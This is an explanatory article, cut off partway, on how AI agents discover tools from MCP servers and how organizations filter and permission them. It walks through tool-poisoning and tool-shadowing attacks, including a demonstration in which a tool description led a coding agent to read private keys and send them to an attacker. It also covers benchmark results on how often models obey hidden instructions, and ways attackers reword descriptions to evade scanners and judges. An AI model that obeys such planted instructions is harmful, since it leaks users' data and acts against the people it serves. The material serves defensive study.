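# Policy filtering and permission binding for tools an AI agent discovers from external servers

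## How an agent discovers tools on an external server

Policy filtering and permission binding control which outside tools an AI agent can use, and with what authority. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a mail search or a refund function, to carry out a task. Many agents get their tools from servers that other people run. The agent connects to a server, requests a list of its tools, and passes the list to the model. A policy filter determines which of those tools the model sees. Permission binding attaches checks and credentials with limited permissions to the tools that remain.

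The usual standard for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an AI application list and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic launched it as an open standard in November 2024. Before that, developers typically wrote a custom integration for each pairing of an agent and a service. With MCP, a single integration lets an agent reach any server that follows the standard. Thousands of servers now exist. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits when it announced the current specification, dated 2026-07-28.

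### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces output, usually text, so it can't open a network connection or look inside a mailbox itself. To give it a tool, a program adds a description of the tool to the model's context, which is everything the model works from at a given step, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. When the model "calls" the tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each input. The program reads the request, does the work and adds the result to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with another call. Every call therefore passes through ordinary software before it has any effect, and that software can refuse it.

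MCP divides this software into three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, connects to servers and controls what enters the model's context. The code editor Visual Studio Code is one example. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it runs either on the user's machine or on a remote machine reached over the internet.

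The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the information it needs and be unable to see into other servers. Although servers can't read each other's data directly, their tool definitions and results can still end up in the same model's context.

The later steps use an invented example in which a company runs a customer-support agent that connects to two servers with seven tools in total.

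| Server | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | `search` | Finds messages in the support mailbox |
| Mail | `list_labels` | Lists the mailbox's labels |
| Mail | `create_draft` | Saves a reply for a person to send |
| Mail | `delete_everything` | Empties the mailbox |
| Ticket | `search` | Finds support tickets |
| Ticket | `read_ticket` | Returns the text of one ticket |
| Ticket | `refund_customer` | Pays money back to a customer |

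The company wants the agent to look up a customer's problem, draft a reply, and possibly issue some refunds within limits. It doesn't need the agent to be able to empty the mailbox, but the mail server offers a tool for that to every client with sufficient access.

### Listing the tools

Discovery begins when a client sends its server a `tools/list` request. (The client may first send `server/discover` to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports, but it doesn't have to.) The server returns an array of tool definitions, in several pages if the list is long. The mail server's definition of `create_draft` might look like this:

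```json
{
  "name": "create_draft",
  "title": "Create draft",
  "description": "Save a reply as a draft. Does not send it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Customer's address" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools defines the fields. The `name` identifies the tool in a call. Names should be unique within a server, but two servers can use the same one, as the mail and ticket servers do with `search`, and the host then has to tell the tools apart. The `title` is an optional label shown to people. The `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The `inputSchema` lists the inputs and their types in JSON Schema format. An input can have its own description,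 as in the example, so the schema can also contain free text. A definition can also include icons, an `outputSchema` for the result, and annotations, which are the server's claims about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Whoever runs the server writes all of this. The protocol has no step that tests whether a description is true.

MCP doesn't prescribe how an application manages the model's context, so the host decides what to do with the list. An introductory guide from the Model Context Protocol project describes a common arrangement in which the application fetches the tools of all its connected servers and pools them in one registry for the model. Similarly, OpenAI's developer interface imports a server's tools into the model's context unless the developer names a smaller set in the `allowed_tools` parameter. According to OpenAI's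 *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool*, the default can bring in dozens of tools, each adding hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the model's input.

For that reason, some hosts no longer load every definition at the start. The Model Context Protocol project's advice to client developers gives the example of a large collection of tools that takes up about 150,000 tokens if the host loads every definition and about 2,000 if it loads only what the task requires. The project suggests switching to the second method once definitions fill a set share of the context window, for example 1% to 5%. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now starts a session with only tool names and each server's general instructions, and fetches full definitions when the model searches for them. Version 3 of Kiro, another coding agent, also loads definitions on demand.

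So we can no longer assume that a host gives the model every definition at once. On-demand loading saves tokens, but by itself it doesn't keep any tool from the model. If the support agent's model searched for a way to clear out old mail, the search could well return `delete_everything`. Keeping that tool from the model requires a separate rule.

### What the model reads and what the user sees

The description matters so much because the model has little other information about a tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats tool selection as a function of the user's request and the visible metadata of the available tools. That function doesn't take the tool's code as an input, even though the code determines what a call does. One failure the paper identifies is the missed invocation, where the right tool exists but the model doesn't select it.

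A server's operator can also write a tool's description to get models to call it more often. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested edits to descriptions, including longer text, a more professional tone and phrases such as "Trusted by OpenAI". Across ten models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, every edit tested had an overall advantage over the original wording. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may be harder to sway with a stock phrase, but they still choose tools based on text that the server supplies.

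The user may see much less of a tool's definition than the model does. The specification recommends that applications show which tools they expose to the model and ask for confirmation of operations, but a host could do both with just a list of tool titles and a confirmation button. In its instructions for approvals, OpenAI tells developers to review the requested tool and its arguments. Someone who approves "Create draft" on that basis may not have read the description that led the model to pick it. Attackers can exploit this gap through tool poisoning, which means placing instructions to the model inside a tool definition.

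### Calling a tool

Suppose the model needs to read ticket 4127. It outputs a call to `read_ticket` with that number as the argument. The host finds the server that owns the tool, and the client for that server sends a `tools/call` request with the name and the argument. The server runs its code and returns a result, which is usually text but can also include images, audio or links. If the call fails for a reason the model might be able to fix, such as a date in the wrong format, the server marks the result as an error, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can try again. A server can also request more input from the user before it finishes, in which case the client collects the answer and includes it when repeating the call.

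The result then enters the context, which now contains the text a customer wrote in ticket 4127 along with the company's instructions and the tool definitions.

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, while the specification's page on tools only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. In practice, developers often decide whether approval is needed. For example, OpenAI's interface requires approval by default, but the developer can turn this off for selected tools or for a whole server.

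### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous specification, a client and server began by exchanging versions and capabilities in a handshake. Over the web, the server could then issue a session identifier for the client to repeat on every later request. When previewing the 2026-07-28 revision, the Model Context Protocol project explained that this pinned the client to one running copy of the server. That revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own version and capability information, so any copy of the server can answer it.

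According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page, tool lists no longer vary with the connection. A list may still change over time. It may also depend on the caller's authorization, so the ticket server can leave out `refund_customer` for a caller whose access token (the credential a client presents to a server) doesn't permit refunds. But the server must not start offering `refund_customer` because the agent has just called `read_ticket`. This helps anyone who reviews tools before an agent uses them, since a reviewer with the same access as the agent should get the same list at the same moment. However, a hostile server can break this rule and send harmless definitions to a reviewer and different ones to an agent.

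The revision also requires servers to attach a cache lifetime to each list. The field `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh after receiving it, so a value of 300,000 means five minutes. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page describes this as a hint because the server may change its tools before the time runs out. Some servers notify subscribed clients of a change, which makes the stored copy stale immediately. A client without notifications could use an outdated definition until the lifetime expires.

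Long tool lists arrive in pages, and each page has its own lifetime. If the tools change while a client is fetching pages, the client can end up with duplicate or missing tools. A client that needs a consistent snapshot, for instance to compare current definitions with approved ones, should start again from the first page.

A second field, `cacheScope`, controls who may receive a cached tool list. If it is `private`, a cache may reuse the list only for requests with the same authorization. If it is `public`, a shared cache may give the list to anyone, even if the original caller had to log in. If the ticket server wrongly marked a manager's list as public, a gateway (a program between hosts and servers) could serve it to a junior colleague's agent. That agent would then see `refund_customer`. The server should still refuse the call, because under the specification servers must not rely on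 `cacheScope` alone for access control. The official Python kit defaults to the cautious settings, a lifetime of zero and a private scope, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page.

Under the revision, HTTP requests also include the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can block a call to a tool such as `delete_everything` without parsing the message body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

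### Where the danger lies and where the controls go

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It's possible because instructions and data both reach the model as text in one context. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a web page with instructions for a model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a URL. When the agent fetches that URL, it discloses the email address to whoever runs the site. For the support agent, the easiest place to put such text is a ticket, because any customer can write one.

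An attacker can do harm through the agent's own access, without stealing a password. The agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, the agent may have rights over the support mailbox that a customer doesn't have. If the text of a customer's ticket gets the model to call `delete_everything`, the mail server receives a well-formed request with a valid credential and has no obvious reason to refuse it.

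Least privilege is the principle that each program should have only the access its task requires. It reduces what the author of a malicious ticket can gain, though it doesn't help a model recognize the ticket as malicious. An agent with no access to `delete_everything` can't empty the mailbox, whatever the model outputs. The principle is harder to apply than this example suggests. In OpenAI's example, the tool for customer records was read-only, but the address still leaked because the agent could also fetch web pages.

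A host or gateway can apply least privilege at several points between the server's answer and a completed call. It first decides whether to admit the mail and ticket servers. It then puts their tool definitions into one safe form and gives the two `search` tools different names, so that a policy rule can identify which one it covers. Next, it compares each definition with the approved version and blocks any that have changed. The policy filter removes the tools this agent may not use before the model sees the list. When the model calls a tool, a check outside the model tests the tool and its arguments before the client sends anything. Finally, the host or gateway attaches a credential, often an OAuth access token, that is valid only for that server and grants no more permission than the call needs.

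## Attacks hidden in tool descriptions, and how well they are detected

In tool poisoning, an attacker who controls a tool definition can use it to instruct the model directly, without waiting for the model to call a tool or open a document. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025 and demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

### The Cursor demonstration

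Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how the company's researchers connected Cursor to a server whose only visible purpose was to add two numbers. Besides the numbers, its tool accepted a free-text note. The description began with a line about addition and continued with instructions to read two files on the user's computer and copy them into the note. One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which often include credentials. The other was a private key for logging in to remote machines. The attack then went as follows:

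1. Cursor fetched the tool list and placed the full description in the model's context.
2. The user asked for a sum, and the model chose the adding tool.
3. Before calling the tool, the model followed the description and read the files, using Cursor's own access to the computer.
4. The model called the tool with the two numbers and the contents of the files, which delivered the files to the attacker's server.

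The description also included a reason for the extra step (the tool supposedly wouldn't work without it) and an instruction to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor displayed a confirmation dialog for the call, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input, so the user couldn't see the key.

In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description falsely claimed that the email tool had to send every message to a particular address to prevent a technical fault. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

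That attack doesn't require the agent to call the adding tool. The descriptions share one context and nothing in MCP confines each to its own tool, so a sentence about email works as well in the adding tool's description as in the email tool's. The session record then contains a call to the trusted email tool and none to the malicious server. A host that only watches for calls to suspicious tools would miss the attack, and deciding never to use the adding tool wouldn't protect a user. The host has to keep the description away from the model to remove the danger.

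### What an attacker can aim for

Suppose an attacker has taken over the ticket server in the support example, while the mail server remains honest.

To make the model leak data, the attacker could add an optional input to `read_ticket` and describe it as a place for "background" that should include the customer's recent emails. A model that complies would search the mailbox and send the messages to the ticket server. The request is in the input schema, so someone who checks only the tool's main description won't find it. In a milder version, the tool requests more data than it needs. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests health data on the pretext of preventing allergic reactions.

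Another aim is to change how the model uses a different server's tool, as in the email experiment. Researchers often call this tool shadowing. For example, the description of the ticket server's `search` tool could falsely state that `create_draft` must address all replies to a "routing" mailbox. The company has some protection here, because a person sends the drafts and might notice the wrong address. If a false rule led the model to call `delete_everything`, no one would review the call before it ran.

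An attacker may also just want the model to prefer their tool. If the ticket server's `search` claims to cover all customer correspondence, the model may use it instead of the mail server's `search`, and the ticket server then receives queries it should not have seen. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) calls this preference manipulation and notes that it can work even when a trusted alternative is available. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* showed that flattering edits to a description can have this effect without including a command. Zhao and colleagues point out that a server's operator might use such wording for purely commercial reasons.

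An attacker can also automate the writing of a tool's documentation. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes one such attack, ToolHijacker, which uses optimization software to search for wording that makes the model choose the attacker's tool.

### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning could work, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it did. The researchers built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases from examples and the server's list of tools. The researchers then checked by hand that one of the server's legitimate tools could carry out the malicious action.

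The cases followed three templates. In the first, the poisoned tool imitated a common function, such as telling the time, and a request for that function triggered an unrelated action. In the second, the tool was presented as a background check that applied before other actions, such as any file operation. In the third, parameter tampering, the model made the call the user wanted but changed an input, such as the recipient of an email. Parameter tampering had the highest average success rate, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for imitated functions and 26.7% for background checks. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble noticing it because the call still matches the user's request.

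According to Wang and colleagues' design rules, an effective malicious description states when to act, what to do and why it's supposedly necessary. The "when" appears to matter a great deal. They also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b with reasoning turned on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built attacks. This is probably because a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one of many and needs a cue that links it to the user's request. Stock phrases for overriding earlier instructions made little difference, raising the average success rate by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

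For each case, the researchers put the poisoned tool definition in the model's instructions alongside the legitimate ones, gave the model the user's request and recorded which calls it produced. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. Attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two settings.

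OpenAI's o1-mini complied with the hidden instructions 72.8% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 70.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3%, while Qwen3-14b without reasoning complied only 5.1% of the time. More capable models often did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions. For example, Qwen3-8b complied 14.0% of the time without reasoning and 41.8% with it.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text, so a low success rate doesn't mean that a model recognized the attack. In 18.9% of the failures that the researchers broke down by type, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failure because the attack isn't stealthy, but it might still work for an attacker who collects data through the tool's own inputs, as in the adding-tool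 demonstration.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The attack texts were fixed in advance and not tuned to get past any defense.

### Tests in working applications

MCPTox gives the model a list of tools and checks its answer. Zhao and colleagues instead ran their attacks in complete applications. They built twelve malicious servers, each attacking through a different component, such as startup code, tool metadata or tool results. They installed these in Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple host they made with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each server 15 times on every combination of host and model that could support its attack, starting a new conversation each time.

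The server with poisoned tool metadata succeeded in 89.3% of runs on average, and in every run for eight of the ten combinations. The main exception was GPT-4o in Cursor, which never complied, although the same model complied in every run in the fast-agent host. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model), GPT-4o's rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. The wording of a system prompt can evidently provide a lot of protection, but Cursor's didn't help o3 or Claude Sonnet 4, which complied every time.

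The 89.3% figure comes from a single malicious server, so it is weak evidence of how other poisoned descriptions would fare. The experiment also shows the limits of inspecting descriptions, since the servers with malicious code behind a tool or malicious content in a tool's results succeeded in every run.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found similar rates. Each attack was run 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and on Cursor. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three. Tool shadowing succeeded much less often, in 20% of runs on Claude Desktop, 53.3% on the OpenAI host and 6.7% on Cursor.

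In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) used a stricter test of success. They counted an attack only if a checking program found that protected data had reached the attacker or an unauthorized action had taken place, and if this could be traced through the call log to the attacker's input. They tried tool poisoning, malicious servers and instructions hidden in images on each of three workflows, which handled email, processed documents and monitored cryptocurrency. They used twelve attack templates and two prompt styles, with three trials of each, and completed 2,579 runs across four models.

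Overall, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Tool poisoning succeeded least often of the three types, at 22.6%, compared with 34.5% for malicious servers and 38.7% for images. Attacks that combined several malicious cues succeeded less often than those with a single cue, perhaps because a longer chain of steps has more chances to fail. For tool poisoning, the rates were 16.8% and 28.3%. The paper is from 2026, but its models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, so its results are weak evidence about newer models.

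### Results on 2026 models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests in July 2026, combining 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to tools: 11 agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's interface used directly. In each run, they connected the agent to a legitimate server with file and web tools and to a malicious server, gave it a harmless user request, and planted a secret for the attack to steal.

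The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The average hides very large differences between models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
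| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models clearly resist these attacks better than its older ones. They also refuse openly, which hardly any model did in MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Newer models are not always more resistant, however. Mistral Large 3 complied about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. A model can also recognize an attack and still carry it out, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures, when it identified the text as a prompt injection but made the attacker's tool call.

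DeepSeek-R1's results show why rates should not be compared across studies. It complied 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies differ in their attacks, surrounding software and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli count a run as successful if the model sends a call aimed at the attacker, even if no data gets out. In 12.1% of the successes, the secret verifiably reached the attacker's address. Another 23.0% made contact without delivering the secret. In most of the rest, the model called a dummy tool on the malicious server that recorded the request and sent nothing further.

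The low rates may partly reflect training, because all 45 scenarios derive from published techniques and the models that did best may have seen similar attacks before. Attacks with new wording could succeed more often against these models.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a smaller improvement for tools that web pages offer to an agent in the browser. In the five conditions that relied on how a tool was framed, the newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made the malicious call between 0% and 59% of the time on average, depending on the condition. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 0% to 74%. The newer models still differed a lot, with rates of 78% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the condition that averaged 59%.

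A company that can choose its model can therefore reduce its risk considerably, but it can't expect much help from the framework. Shaikh and Montaruli audited the code of all twelve configurations and found that none checked the content of tool descriptions. They reported problems to the projects' developers, and the developers of LangChain, one of the most popular frameworks, replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation."

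### Scanning the text

If the framework doesn't check descriptions, a separate program can do so before the host passes them to the model. The simplest is a text scanner, which compares each description with a set of patterns, such as a command followed by the name of a tool, a web address or a block of encoded text. It is fast, uses little compute, and can report exactly which rule a description broke.

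Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instruction patterns, encoded content and a length of more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, and the instruction-pattern check alone would have caught all 20. Some of the other 25 placed the malicious text outside the description, where the scanner didn't check. Others phrased the instruction as a statement of policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters.

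The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. Six of these had a good reason to mention another tool, such as telling the model that a newer version existed. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because, as *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) observes, a description explains how to use something, so even a benign one reads like instructions. Rules strict enough to catch more attacks will also reject more harmless tools.

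Hao and Tan's checks, at the other end of this trade-off, look for risky design in general, such as a description that sets a routing policy or an input that accepts any destination. In a small test, they caught all 12 flaws but raised 9 false alarms in the 12 cases without a flaw.

Available products have done no better than the simple scanner. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their twelve attack types, and ran two open-source scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which relies on patterns and on the flow of data between tools, detected four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It also had to launch each server to scan it, so any malicious startup code would run before the scan finished. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, caught many servers with malicious code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool metadata. Because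 every server was malicious, the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

### Asking a model to judge

AI-Infra-Guard uses a model as a judge, which reads a description and decides whether it contains an attack. This should help detect reworded attacks, since a language model can recognize the same request in different words or in another language. The judge in *MCP-ITP* (2026), for example, checks for hidden instructions, attempts to replace a legitimate tool and actions beyond the tool's normal function, then answers yes or no with a reason. It is instructed to answer "no" if it isn't sure, which should reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks.

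*Spoofing the Toolbox* reports that a simple prompted judge caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's optimized tool descriptions on one set of tasks and 78.7% on another. These descriptions got past four specialized MCP detectors, including the scanners MCP-Scanner and MCP-Shield.

That success doesn't carry over to an attacker who prepares for the judge. MCP-ITP, an attack framework, specializes in poisoned tools that do harm without the agent ever calling them. It tests candidate descriptions on a judge to see which ones look malicious, so the attacker can discard those. Shaikh and Montaruli report that it achieved a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection.

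Many products combine methods. Cisco's MCP Scanner, as *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes it, uses both text rules and a model's judgment. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such systems, including a separate one named MCP-Guard, which works in three stages. Text patterns quickly remove obvious attacks, a neural network trained on MCP threats scores what remains, and a language model helps decide the uncertain cases. This saves money because the language model processes only a few descriptions. But the survey gives no detection rates, and MCP-Guard was among the detectors that ToolHijacker evaded.

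A model can also watch the agent while it works. Yang and colleagues tested MCIP, a defense of this type for MCP, and found that it stopped 4.4% of tool-poisoning attempts. It also raised the cost of a round of testing on Claude Desktop from $0.41 to $0.76.

### Inspecting the model's decision

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MindGuard, designed to measure how much a tool's description influenced a call, regardless of how the description is worded.

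MindGuard estimates this influence from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier pieces of text when it produces the next one. It divides the context into parts, such as the user's request and each tool's description, and divides the model's call into the choice of tool and the input values. It discards text that attracts attention regardless of its meaning, a known quirk of these models. To estimate how much each remaining part of the context influenced each part of the call, it squares the attention weights between them and sums the squares, so that a few strong links count for more than many weak ones.

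A legitimate call should depend mainly on the user's request and on the description of the tool that the model is calling. MindGuard therefore calculates a ratio for every other tool in the context:

```text
                      influence of the other tool's description
anomaly ratio = ---------------------------------------------------------
                influence of the request + influence of the called tool's

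description
```

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the other tool as the source. Suppose the support agent calls `create_draft`. The user's request has an influence of 0.4 on the recipient's address, and the description of `create_draft` has an influence of 0.2. If the ticket server's `search` has an influence of 0.06, its ratio is 0.1 and the call goes ahead. If `search` contains the false routing rule and has an influence of 0.9, its ratio is 1.5, above every threshold Wang and colleagues tried.

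They tested MindGuard on calls that models had made in MCPTox, and added ordinary calls from contexts with no poisoned tool. For Qwen3-8b without reasoning, the results depended on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls detected | False alarms, poisoned tool present but without effect | False alarms, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
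| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

These results are far better than any text scanner's, although the detection rates are based on only 68 poisoned calls. MindGuard also added less than a second per decision. It identified the right tool in 98.6% of the attacks it detected, averaged across the study's seven model settings.

The main obstacle to using MindGuard is that it needs the model's internal attention weights. A company can read these weights if it runs an open model on its own machines, but if it uses a commercial model over the internet, only the model's provider could run the check.

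MindGuard's scope is also narrow. The ratio treats the called tool's own description as a legitimate influence, so it won't raise an alarm when the model chooses a tool because of exaggerated claims in that description. The ratio also doesn't cover instructions in the results of earlier calls. MindGuard doesn't assess calls to the poisoned tool itself, so in the adding-tool demonstration it would have had to catch the attack when the model read the private files.

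Wang and colleagues did not test the detector against attacks designed to evade it. They argue that evasion would be difficult because text that changes a decision should also attract the model's attention, and because outsiders can't see a closed model's attention weights. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic and that attention isn't strictly causal. An attacker could practice on an open model, where the weights are visible, and hope that the attack also works on a closed one.

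### When the attacker can rewrite

Most of these detection rates were measured on fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it passes. If a judge catches 85% of wordings, an attacker who writes 20 versions can expect three to pass, and needs only one. If the scanner is open source, as mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard are, the attacker can test versions in private and publish only one that passed. Keeping a judge's prompt secret makes this testing harder, but the attacker can still test against a similar judge. Rates measured on fixed attacks therefore probably overstate how well a scanner would detect a determined attacker.

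Scanning is still worth doing, because many attackers won't go to this trouble. A simple scanner can remove crude attacks and copies of published ones, and a judge can catch some of the subtler ones. Both are most useful for deciding what a person should read. At the 7.2% false-alarm rate, a company with 500 harmless tools would have about 36 flagged descriptions to review, which is manageable. The support company has only seven tools, so someone can read every definition in full, including the input descriptions. A reviewer who finds a sentence about `create_draft` in the ticket server's `search` has good reason to ask why it's there.

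A clean scan is much weaker evidence than an alarm. It shows only that the description didn't match any attack the detector can recognize, and it doesn't cover the code behind the tool. Passing the scan is therefore not a reason to give a tool more access. If the false rule in `search` reaches the model, the damage depends on which other tools the agent has and whether any software outside the model checks the recipient's address.

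## Deciding which servers an agent may use

A poisoned description can't reach the model if the host never connects to the server that supplies it. The first control is therefore a decision about which servers the agent may use. It's easy to assume that ordinary connection security takes care of this, but it answers different questions. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, distinguishes three:

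| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the host reach the address it meant to reach? | TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses |
| May this user use the server? | OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account |
| Has the organization approved the server as a source of tools, and for how sensitive data? | A separate decision by the organization |

With TLS, a server proves that it controls the domain name in its address. An attacker who registers a domain that resembles the mail provider's can get a valid certificate for it, and the host will set up an encrypted connection to the attacker's server. If that server has a login page, an employee can log in and approve access, which completes OAuth. TLS and OAuth have both worked correctly, but the support agent now has the attacker's tool definitions in its context.

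### Allowlists in the host's settings

The simplest way to decide which servers an agent may use is a list of approved servers that an administrator maintains and the host enforces. Claude Code has no such list by default, so anyone who runs it can connect to any server. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, the company reviews servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its public directory, but it doesn't audit their security.

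An administrator can install a file that gives every user the same fixed set of servers and blocks all others. A less rigid option is an allowlist, from which users pick the servers they want. If the support company ran its agent on Claude Code, the allowlist could look like this:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mail.example.com/*" },
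    { "serverUrl": "https://tickets.example.com/*" }
  ]
}
```

Without the first setting, Claude Code merges the administrator's allowlist with any in the user's own settings, so users can approve extra servers for themselves. After merging, Claude Code checks a denylist, which overrides everything else, and then the allowlist.

An allowlist entry can identify a server by its web address, by the command that starts it (for a server on the user's machine) or by its name. Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control, because the user chooses it and can call any server `github`. Once the allowlist contains a web address, every remote server has to match an address, so a user can't get one approved by renaming it.

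Matching a server by its command is stricter than matching by name, but an approved command can still run different code. The command and all its arguments have to match exactly, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't compare environment variables, some of which change what code the program loads at startup. If the command names a package to download, the package's code can also change while the command stays the same, unless the company pins a version.

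The checks don't apply to some servers. For example, Anthropic's desktop app passes some servers directly to Claude Code sessions on the same machine, and an administrator has to control those servers through the organization's account settings. Anyone who relies on an allowlist should find out which connections it doesn't cover.

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a very similar system, down to the names of the settings. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced its general release in August 2026 for the Copilot app, the command-line version and Visual Studio Code. Copilot blocks the server if the configuration is malformed. If several layers of policy apply, a server must pass all of them. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that in Visual Studio Code, administrators deliver these lists through centrally managed settings,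 and a denylist entry overrides the allowlist.

All of these lists approve or block whole servers. When the company adds the mail server's address, it allows `delete_everything` along with the three tools it wants.

### Registries and company logins

A private registry is a company's own catalog of approved servers. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) describes how developers can find and install approved servers from this registry, and how a "Registry only" policy stops them from running any others.

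The second purpose has not worked out well. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, the policy matches servers only by name or identifier, and users can get around it by editing configuration files. GitHub now recommends the managed settings file instead and isn't prioritizing further work on the registry method, which is still in preview. A registry can still be a convenient catalog, but this one doesn't reliably block servers.

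The official MCP Registry is a public catalog of servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove they own the name they publish under, so only the owner of `example.com` can list a server as `com.example/tickets`. This makes impersonation harder, but an attacker can still publish a malicious server under their own domain. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. It is still in preview and doesn't accept private servers.

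A company can also control access through its identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), became stable in June 2026, and the MCP project reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta are adopting it. An administrator decides centrally which servers each employee may use, and the employee then reaches all of them with one login. This settles the second and third questions together, but only for clients and servers that support the extension. The company still needs an allowlist in the host to stop employees from connecting to unrelated servers.

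### A signed statement from the server

An allowlist records a server's address, but usually not who examined the server or how sensitive the data it handles may be. Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission adds both pieces of information. Metere's company, Enclawed LLC, ships the system in its agent software, so the paper describes the vendor's own product.

Each server publishes a short statement at a fixed path on its own address. The ticket server's might look like this:

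```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.tickets",
  "publisher": "ticket-vendor",
  "version": "4.0.2",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
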